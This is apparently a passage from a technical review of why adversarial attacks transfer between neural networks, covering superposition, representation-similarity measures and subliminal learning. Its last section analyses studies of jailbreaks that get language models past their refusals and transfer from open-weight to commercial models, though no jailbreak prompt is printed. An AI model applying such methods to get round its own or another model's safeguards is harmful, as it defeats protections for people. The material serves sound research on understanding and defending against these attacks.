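A ReLU weakens the rule but doesn't eliminate it. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations, in which each feature tends to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks arranged the features in a circle, as the linear ones did. With six to ten, they arranged them in antipodal pairs instead, and the ReLU blocked the interference.

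The researchers then trained autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" lying towards December. Interference is useful here because "December" adds to the readout for "Christmas", and "Christmas" is more likely to occur when "December" does. Weight decay favours such linear solutions because their squared weights add up to only 1,000, compared with 10,000 if every word has a direction of length 1. So the data should constrain the geometry most when the bottleneck is tight or the training penalises large weights.

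Elhage and colleagues had already found that, when there is room, their toy models represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions. With less room, the models put these features side by side, so that they reinforce each other. With still less, they merge the features and represent only their sum. Elhage and colleagues also asked whether different models would group the same features together, and concluded that correlations strongly influence the grouping.

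### Three kinds of training data

To test whether shared geometry leads to transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained toy classifiers on three kinds of input:

- **Uncorrelated.** Each input is active or inactive independently of the others.
- **Paired.** Each input of one class has a partner in another class, and the two become active together.
- **Global.** The classes lie on an imaginary circle. For each example, the experimenters pick a random angle φ, and an input of class *k* is active with probability $p_{\text{base}} + A\cos(\varphi + 2\pi k/K)$, where *K* is the number of classes. Neighbouring classes are therefore often active together.

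They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs. They measured geometric similarity as the correlation between the two networks' lists of overlaps, matched by class label. The correlation is 1 if the overlaps follow the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then attacked one network in each pair and tried the same inputs on the other. The table shows their averages, with one transfer rate for each kind of data.

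| Training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 in 10 | 90 in 30 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

The linear rule would suggest this order. Uncorrelated data do not determine the arrangement. Global correlations have two dominant principal components, so a linear autoencoder would place six classes at the corners of a hexagon in a fixed order. These networks are classifiers, not autoencoders, so the rule need not hold exactly, but the high similarity suggests that it holds approximately.

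The 98% comes from toy models with one linear bottleneck, so it is not an estimate for image classifiers or language models. The toy-model results also call for some caution. With paired data, similarity at the two larger sizes is only slightly above the uncorrelated level, so one would expect transfer there to be well below 33%. The uncorrelated figures are also a little strange, because independently arranged networks should have an average similarity of zero. Something besides the deliberate correlations must have made these networks slightly alike.

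A bigger problem is that changing the correlations changes the attacked inputs as well as the similarity between networks. It can also make each network easier to fool, as an earlier experiment by the same group found, and networks that are easier to fool will probably be fooled by more transferred attacks. Comparing only pairs trained on the same kind of data would avoid this problem. If attacks transferred more between the more similar of these pairs, the case for geometry would be much stronger. The significance tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because each network appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

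### When co-active features merge

The replicators also found that similarity and transfer were both lowest for uncorrelated data, higher for paired data and highest for global data. Their values for paired and global data differed from the published ones, which they attribute to different parameter choices.

In the original paper, Stevinson and colleagues describe the mechanism as interference avoidance, in which features that are often active together are arranged to interfere as little as possible. When features come in pairs, this should make partners perpendicular, but in the replication they tilted towards each other.

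To find out why, the replicators varied how often an active feature's partner was also active, and repeated this at several bottleneck widths. When the bottleneck was wide enough, partners' directions stayed close to perpendicular however strongly their activity was correlated. In the narrowest bottlenecks, the directions moved closer together as the correlation increased, until each pair shared one direction and only about three directions remained. This fits the order of preference that Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022, and the constructive interference in the word experiments.

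Avoidance is therefore only half of the mechanism, because the data can pull features together as well as push them apart. The explanation of transfer still holds, since it requires only that the data determine how features are arranged. But merging has a drawback that avoidance does not: if two classes share exactly the same direction, a linear network without biases can't determine which of them has the larger sum, which the task requires it to do.

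### Class geometry in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues measured how consistent class directions are across image classifiers trained with different random seeds. The table gives the correlation between the networks' overlaps. The networks are vision transformers, except on STL-10, where they are ResNet-50s. The columns show the bottleneck width divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
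|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

These values are high, far above what random directions would give. The arrangement also makes sense to people, with "cat" close to "dog". So the same classes overlap in separately trained classifiers, at least when the classifiers share a design and a dataset.

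But this measures how consistent the geometry is, not how often attacks transfer. According to the ICML paper's abstract, similar interference patterns explain transfer, but the toy results support that claim much better than these results do. The measure also ignores the size of the overlaps, so two networks can score as highly consistent even when their overlaps are too small to help an attacker much. On CIFAR-10, the average overlap falls from 0.61 in the narrowest bottleneck to 0.12 in the widest, while the consistency falls only to 0.80.

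In a deep network, the best small perturbation also depends on *J*, the matrix that describes how the bottleneck responds to changes in the image. For two networks to share the same best attack, their earlier layers must also respond to the image in matching ways. *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* restates a theorem that, for small attacks on two smooth networks, puts an upper limit on transfer, which falls as the networks' gradients become less alike. The table shows agreement in $w_t - w_s$ but doesn't show whether *J* matches.

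The consistency isn't universal either. Stevinson and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on about 15 million images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the same kind of bottleneck. The model classified almost every image correctly, but its classes were about equally far apart and their order varied randomly between runs. The researchers think networks trained only on CIFAR-10 order the classes consistently because they tend to confuse the same pairs. Without that confusion, nothing determines the order. If so, the most accurate classifiers may have the least consistent class geometry, which would weaken the case that this geometry explains why attacks transfer between them.

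### Making two networks less alike

If shared features cause transfer, training two networks to have different features should reduce it. Wiedeman and Wang (2021) tried this in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, before superposition became part of the discussion. They first trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits while forcing their weights to be far apart. The distance made no difference to transfer, apparently because one network's late activations were still almost a linear function of the other's.

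They then added a penalty for this linear relationship:

$$\log SS_{\text{total}} - \log SS_{\text{res}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total variation in the second network's activations, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the best linear prediction from the first network's activations doesn't explain. The networks have to respond to the images differently to reduce the penalty, because the linear prediction would adapt if they only rotated or stretched their activations.

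Transfer fell considerably, but by less as the attacks grew stronger. Accuracy on clean images changed little with decorrelation, rising from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and falling from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. A company could defend its network by training it to differ from the model that an attacker is likely to practise on. But the method doesn't make either network robust to attacks on itself, and Wiedeman and Wang note that many stronger attacks still transfer. It also requires a lot of computation for large layers, and they tested pairs of classifiers only on digits.

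Stevinson and colleagues think their framework explains this result. Wiedeman and Wang suspected instead that the penalty makes the two networks learn different non-robust features. The experiment changes both which information the networks extract and how they arrange it, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Klause and Bunzel (2025) later tested many more networks in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They compared 20 image classifiers using centered kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. Similarity seemed to go with transfer for some source networks but not for others, and no attack showed a consistent correlation across all of them.

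This counts only slightly against the geometric account. The score compares the arrangement of natural images, which may not reflect how the networks' features overlap under attack. The pairs' similarity scores also varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57, and most attacks transferred so often that there was little variation to explain. A decision tree did predict the success of some attacks accurately from similarity and network depth, but those attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a typical spread of 3 percentage points, so guessing the average would also have come close. Most transferred attacks even succeeded more often than the 87% average for attacks on the networks they were made for, which is hard to explain and makes the figures difficult to rely on.

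### Shared overlaps or shared patterns?

The data account of Ilyas and colleagues and the superposition account both attribute transfer to the data, so finding that similar data lead to more transfer doesn't favour either. In the data account, the networks share a fragile pattern that helps to predict the label, whereas in the superposition account they share an arrangement of features, and the inputs that an attacker exploits may have nothing to do with either class.

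Attacks could fool the toy networks trained on uncorrelated data, but only 5% transferred between them, even though the networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data. Superposition can therefore make networks vulnerable without making them vulnerable to the same inputs. For an attack to transfer, the networks must also arrange their features similarly, and in these experiments correlation in the data caused them to do so.

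But correlation makes the 98% harder to interpret. In the global data, an active input for one class makes an active input for its neighbour more likely. A network that is short of space might use the first as weak evidence for the second, much as "December" is evidence for "Christmas". A defender of the data account could call that a useful pattern that an attacker can easily change. The constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe makes it hard to separate interference from useful patterns, because an overlap that reflects a real correlation is both interference and evidence.

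A cleaner test would train networks on the same correlated data but force them to arrange their features differently, and keep their clean accuracy equal. Transfer should fall if shared overlaps cause it, but mostly persist if the networks merely rely on the same patterns in the data. Researchers could also check a more detailed prediction of Proposition 2, that an attack that transfers should raise and lower the scores of unrelated classes in the second network in the same proportions as in the first.

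In the image classifiers with bottlenecks, narrow bottlenecks force much larger overlaps between classes than wide ones do, and the overlaps are more consistent on CIFAR-10. If this geometry causes transfer, attacks should transfer better between two narrow networks than between two wide ones, after allowing for differences in accuracy. The data account gives no particular reason to expect this.

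The fine-tuned transformers would also be a useful test, since they share their pretraining but arrange the classes differently. Attacks should transfer poorly between them if class geometry determines transfer, and well if transfer depends on what the pretrained layers detect. Superposition could still contribute even if attacks transferred well, because the networks may have inherited the same feature overlaps in their earlier layers.

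## How alike are the representations of separately trained models?

Researchers compare the feature geometries of two large models indirectly, because nobody has a full list of either model's features. They compare how the models arrange the same inputs, or train a sparse autoencoder on each model and compare the latents. The results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, partly because each measure leaves out something different.

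### What the similarity measures ignore

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of inner products. For each model, subtract every neuron's average activation, then take the inner product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. If the two tables are *K* and *K′*, the linear version of the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}'^2}}$$

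It equals 1 when the tables are proportional. The two models can have different widths, because the score never compares their neurons directly.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only part of each table. For every input, it lists the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the share that appears in both lists. A third method fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measures how accurately the map predicts them.

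Suppose three inputs have the activations (3, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, −1) in one model. A second model has the same activations rotated by 90°: (0, 3), (−1, −1) and (1, −2). A third model triples the second coordinate of the first: (3, 0), (−1, 3) and (−2, −3).

| Inner product of inputs | First model | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
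| 1 and 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 and 3 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | −7 |

The rotation changes none of the inner products, so CKA is exactly 1, although the first neuron's activations in the two models have a correlation of only −0.19. The stretch lowers CKA to 0.73. It also changes the nearest neighbour of inputs 2 and 3, so the models agree on only one neighbour in three. A fitted linear map still predicts the stretched activations perfectly, because it can undo the stretch. (With three inputs in two dimensions it could fit any other arrangement too, which is why researchers should test such maps on new inputs.)

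CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, and it depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Nearest-neighbour scores depend only on which inputs are in each short list of neighbours, not on how far away they are. Fitted maps leave out the most. Stretching a layer changes the overlaps between its features but leaves the score at 1, so a perfect score doesn't show that two models share a feature geometry.

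### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the boldest claim of similarity in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained with different objectives and different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

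They give three reasons to expect this. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also work out an idealised case in which a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For the best such model, the inner product between the representations of observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

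$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so an image model and a text model would learn the same inner products. This resembles the result for linear autoencoders, where the data determine the overlaps between features. But the one-to-one assumption is false for real data, as Huh and colleagues accept. It is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

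Their measurements support a more modest claim than the hypothesis. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. In a comparison across images and text, the representations of better language models shared more neighbours with those of vision models among 1,024 Wikipedia items. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, well above the chance level of just under 0.01, but most neighbours still differed.

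Earlier experiments with model stitching give more practical evidence. A stitched model connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a fitted linear map. Huh and colleagues cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places and found that the combined model still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

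#### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, proposed a stronger version of the hypothesis and tested it on text embeddings, the vectors that a model produces for whole passages. They trained a translator, vec2vec, on vectors from two models, using a million passages for each model with no overlap. The translator maps both sets of vectors into a shared space and back out. It is trained to produce vectors that an adversary network can't distinguish from real ones, with additional penalties for errors in translating a vector there and back and for changes to the inner products between passages.

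They tested the translations by checking how often a translated vector's closest match among 8,192 candidates was the vector for the same text. The table gives this rate for four of the 20 translation directions, first on questions and Wikipedia passages like those used for training, then on medical records.

| Translation | Untranslated | Translated | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
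| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 0% | 93% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the translated column are impressive because the translator had no paired vectors to show which points corresponded. It could match them only by using the shapes of the two point clouds, so models with different designs and training data must share some structure.

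The results on medical records show how much of the translator's success depends on familiar text. Jha and colleagues also report cosine similarities between translated and correct vectors, but these are a poor measure of success. From GTR to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87, while a baseline that was given the candidate vectors scored 0.85 and almost never found the right match. The translator is also nonlinear, and its training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several runs. Two models don't need to have the same feature overlaps for translation between them to succeed.

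#### Matching features between language models

Comparing features tests more directly whether models share a geometry. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two language models and paired each autoencoder latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They then tested whether the decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged similarly in both models. If they are, and "king" lies near "queen" in one model, it should also do so in the other, even if both directions are rotated.

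Lan and colleagues found significantly more similarity than in random pairings, especially in the middle layers. This is direct evidence that language models can share part of their feature geometry, but the comparison somewhat favoured finding similarity. They dropped pairs of features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, which raised the scores considerably, and kept only pairs whose top five tokens shared a keyword. The result therefore applies to the features that match best. Beating random pairings is also a weak test, and each of their main comparisons used two models from the same developer.

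### Scores that grow with the size of the model

Two unrelated models can have a high CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For random, unrelated activations with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, it is roughly $d/(d+n)$, or about 0.5 when both are 1,024. Real activations are less random than this, but chance still inflates the scores of wide models.

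Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This also favours deep models, because more layers give more chances of a high score.

To correct both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that images no longer matched their captions, and recomputed the score many times. Let τ be the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

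$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. When they report the best pair of layers, they also use the best pair from each shuffled comparison.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend with model size largely disappeared. The nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

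Comparing ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items may overstate how alike two models are. Ten items are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection even the nearest item may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidates to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable. The two models share broad categories but make different finer distinctions within them.

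Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did much better, keeping scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues also compared how models rank the distances between all pairs of inputs. The rankings from different vision models had correlations of about 0.82 to 0.95. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of that level, even with the longest captions.

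This counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, but much less against the geometric account of transfer. An attacker usually develops attacks on a model that takes the same kind of input as the target, and the evidence of similarity holds up best for such models.

### Different features from the same network

If sparse autoencoders found a network's true features, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the latents one-to-one, using the best overall match, and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too.

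Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Those with 32,000 latents trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Autoencoders that penalise the total activity of their latents were more stable than those that keep a fixed number active. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Many unmatched latents were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words.

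Both autoencoders were applied to the same network, so their disagreement isn't evidence that separately trained language models have different features. But it does limit what we can learn by comparing networks. If two analyses of one model agree on 30% of its features, we can infer little from a 30% match between two models about how different they are.

The missing features may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under another seed. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or formatting.

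Some of the instability probably arises because autoencoders represent features as single directions where the network uses a small subspace. Two perpendicular axes that describe a plane still describe it after being rotated by 30° within it. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with such subspaces and found that autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the same subspace but divided it into different latents. This supports the weaker claim that the structure is reproducible, even if the list of features is not.

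### Same features, lower score

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, found a different problem with comparing activations. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, have zero mean and vary equally. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the two networks' tables of feature overlaps, then with many inputs

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i,j} (G_a)_{ij}\,(G_b)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G_a)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G_b)_{ij}^2}}$$

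This formula replaces the inner products between inputs in the earlier one with overlaps between features. The score therefore depends both on which features two networks represent and on how they arrange them. Liu and colleagues prove the same formula for representational similarity analysis, which correlates the similarities between inputs in one model with those in another. They also show that fitted linear maps depend on how each network encodes its features.

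The two three-feature networks from the discussion of transfer both represent features 1 and 2 at right angles, but one puts feature 3 at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other puts it at $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. We can compare them with a second pair, in which every feature has its own dimension but the networks share only two of their three features. The formula gives the scores below.

| Pair of networks | Features in common | CKA |
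|---|---|---|
| Three features in two dimensions, arranged differently | 3 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Three features in three dimensions, all perpendicular | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The networks with identical features look less alike. A suitable decoder can recover all three features from each compressed network when only one feature is active at a time, so information need not be missing.

Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with about 1,000 features per network. Pairs of networks that shared all their features could score lower than pairs that shared only some, if the first pairs were compressed more heavily. For *n* features with independent random directions in *m* dimensions, they calculate an expected score of about $m/(m+n)$, which is about 0.06 for 1,000 features in 66 dimensions. Results from compressed sensing suggest that a decoder could recover the features from roughly 66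 dimensions if no more than 16 were active at once, although it may need a few times as many dimensions.

Random directions overlap even when there are enough dimensions for them not to. The same formula gives 0.5 for 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, so a low score does not by itself indicate superposition. But networks that learned their own encodings from different seeds also arranged the same features differently, so the effect isn't confined to random directions.

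Comparing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons can undo much of the reduction in measured similarity. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found that this typically raises similarity scores in toy models. Liu and colleagues later confirmed the result with known features, where the latents recovered most of the lost similarity.

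They then compared layers of two kinds of vision model, DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. This fits superposition, but the test is biased towards that result because they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's latents. A nonlinear encoder trained this way could well beat a linear map on the raw activations even without superposition. The synthetic experiments are more convincing because each autoencoder was trained on only one network.

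This weakens the evidence on both sides of the convergence debate. Low scores alone do not show that two models have different features. A rise in CKA with model size is also ambiguous, because larger models may compress their features less, which raises the score even if their features are no more alike. The correction by Gröger and colleagues does not remove this effect, because it tests only whether the similarity exceeds chance.

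For studying attack transfer, though, CKA's dependence on feature geometry is useful. Two networks can represent the same features and still be vulnerable to different attacks, as in the three-feature pair. Comparing perfectly recovered features would show no difference between those two networks, while CKA shows at least some. The best measure therefore depends on whether the goal is to find out if two models represent the same features or if the same attack will fool both.

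Liu and colleagues assume uncorrelated features, but correlated data made the geometries of toy models much more consistent. Real networks may therefore share more of their overlaps than the random calculation suggests. Liu and colleagues do not determine how large that effect is.

### Similar data, common ancestry and copied outputs

Two models can have similar representations because they learned from similar data, because they started from the same weights, or because one learned from the other's output. Only similarity from the first cause is evidence that separate training leads to the same representation, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish between the three causes.

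Three of the models in the embedding experiments, GTE, Stella and E5, are built on BERT, an older language model. Between these three, the closest vector belonged to the right text at least 99% of the time, even without translating one model's vectors into the other's space. This is almost certainly because their axes come from BERT. There is no reason to expect models that start from different random weights to use the same axes, and the untranslated match was about 0% for every pair that included GTR or Granite, which have other base models. The evidence for convergence therefore comes from translations between models with different bases, and these were the translations that did worst on medical records.

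Sparse autoencoders can share a starting point too. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection used for that work had started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement between layers may have come from the seed.

Models can also become alike when one is trained on another's output, which is harder to recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction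 did not have this effect.

The trait usually failed to pass between models built on different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass it to each other, but they reportedly started from the same initial weights. If the numbers had contained a hidden meaning that any capable model could detect, the base should have mattered less.

A much smaller experiment clarifies the role of the starting weights. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. They then trained a second network to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The second network classified more than half of real digits correctly if it had started from the same weights as the first. With different starting weights, the effect disappeared.

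A short calculation explains why. Let the first model, the teacher, change its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its output on an input *x* then changes by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same original weights and takes one small gradient step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs. Its weights change by

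$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

where η is the size of the step. The inner product of the two changes is therefore

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\big] \ge 0$$

The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from other weights, because its *J* is different and most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the teacher's new trait. The theorem covers only one small training step, while the experiments used many, but it predicts the same dependence on shared starting weights that the experiments found.

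This calculation doesn't require features to overlap. Superposition might still help explain why numbers and owls in particular affect each other, since models with a common base start with the same feature geometry, but the experiments don't test that.

A model's history matters in research on transfer because developers often fine-tune several models from one base, or train a new model on the answers of an older one. If an attack works on two such models, they may owe the shared weakness to that history, and the result is weak evidence about models that a different company trained from scratch. The similarity of two language models' representations also predicts how well some jailbreaks transfer between them, so it matters even more where the similarity came from.

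## Transfer of attacks between language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on several models, so an attacker can develop one on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and then use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. They revised the paper for the ICLR 2026 conference and gave it a bolder title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

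### Scoring transfer and similarity

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A single answer would have been unreliable, because for nearly one in five prompts the ten scores included both 0 and 1.

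The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the jailbreak succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5. To measure transfer from a source model to a target model, the researchers calculated

$$P\big(\mu(p) > \mu(q)\big)$$

where *p* is a random prompt that succeeds on the target, *q* is a random prompt that fails on it, and μ is a prompt's strength on the source. Ties count as half. A score of 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the prompts that work on the target from those that don't, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

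This score does not measure the share of jailbreaks that transfer. If 50 of 100 jailbreaks work on the source but only the strongest five work on the target, the score is 1, even though 90% of the working jailbreaks failed to transfer. Two models can also score above 0.5 without having anything special in common. For example, if half the prompts are so poor that they fail on every model, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of working on any given model, two unrelated models score about 0.67.

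For similarity, the researchers used a version of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 neighbours for each. They took the activations at the last token, 80% of the way through each model. If *G* and *G′* are the two models' sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Two models that share 67 of every 100 neighbours score 0.5, and two unrelated models would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look slightly stronger in their data than in new models.

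### A loose correlation

Transfer scores tended to rise with similarity, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said only that transfer and similarity are loosely correlated. The researchers averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer between each pair of models, so the 380 ordered pairs give 190 distinct results. Averaging hides any difference between attacking a weak model with jailbreaks made for a strong one and doing the reverse.

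No highly similar pair of models had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Among these models, similarity therefore seems sufficient for attacks to transfer, but not necessary.

The lack of exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because few pairs scored above 0.5 for similarity, and models from the same family tend to be the most alike. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family. Angell pointed out that such models may share training data, or one may have been trained on another's output.

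An audience member at the talk argued, as a counterexample, that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, so any correlation found with them is a stronger result. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't show that similarity guarantees transfer. The study didn't compare models before and after refusal training, since all 20 were finished chat models.

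The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But only six models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. A difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs could therefore produce much of the trend.

Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the training also changed much besides the similarity score.

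### Likeness is not superposition

The similarity score is based on which prompts lie close together at one layer. It doesn't measure how many features either model represents or how much those features' directions overlap. Two models without superposition would get a perfect score if they arranged the prompts the same way.

The result is equally compatible with the geometric and data accounts of transfer. Feature overlaps affect where the prompts lie, but models that learned the same fragile patterns would probably also be alike. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to compare pairs of models with the same overall similarity, estimate the features of both models in each pair, and check whether the overlaps predict which jailbreaks transfer. This would be difficult because sparse autoencoders are unstable.

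Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in models' representations, not just safety training's failure to cover unusual inputs. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They accept that the specific mechanism is unknown, and similar models could have sound representations but share a weakness in how refusal depends on them.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from the activations of one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. This suggests that various jailbreaks exploit a common mechanism. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* analyses activations and reports three statistical properties that correlate strongly with the transfer of machine-generated nonsense text. If transfer depends on one such mechanism,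 two models could share it while differing in most other respects, which would explain why some dissimilar pairs of models had high transfer scores.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Rotating all of a network's feature directions leaves its weaknesses to input attacks unchanged, as Proposition 2 of Stevinson and colleagues states for linear classifiers. But an attack on the activations can work on the original network and fail on the rotated one. Suppose a model has two activations and outputs the first, so its readout is (1, 0). A second model has the same activations rotated by 90° and the readout (0, 1), so it computes the same output. Adding (1, 0) to the activations changes the first model's output but not the second's.

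A change to the input that moves the first model's activations by (0.5, 0) moves the second model's by (0, 0.5), and both outputs rise by 0.5. Adding (0.5, 0) directly to the activations also raises the first model's output by 0.5, but it doesn't change the second model's output, because that model's readout gives the first activation no weight.

With more dimensions, a random rotation almost never preserves much of the effect. For 4,096 activations, Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over below one in 100 million.

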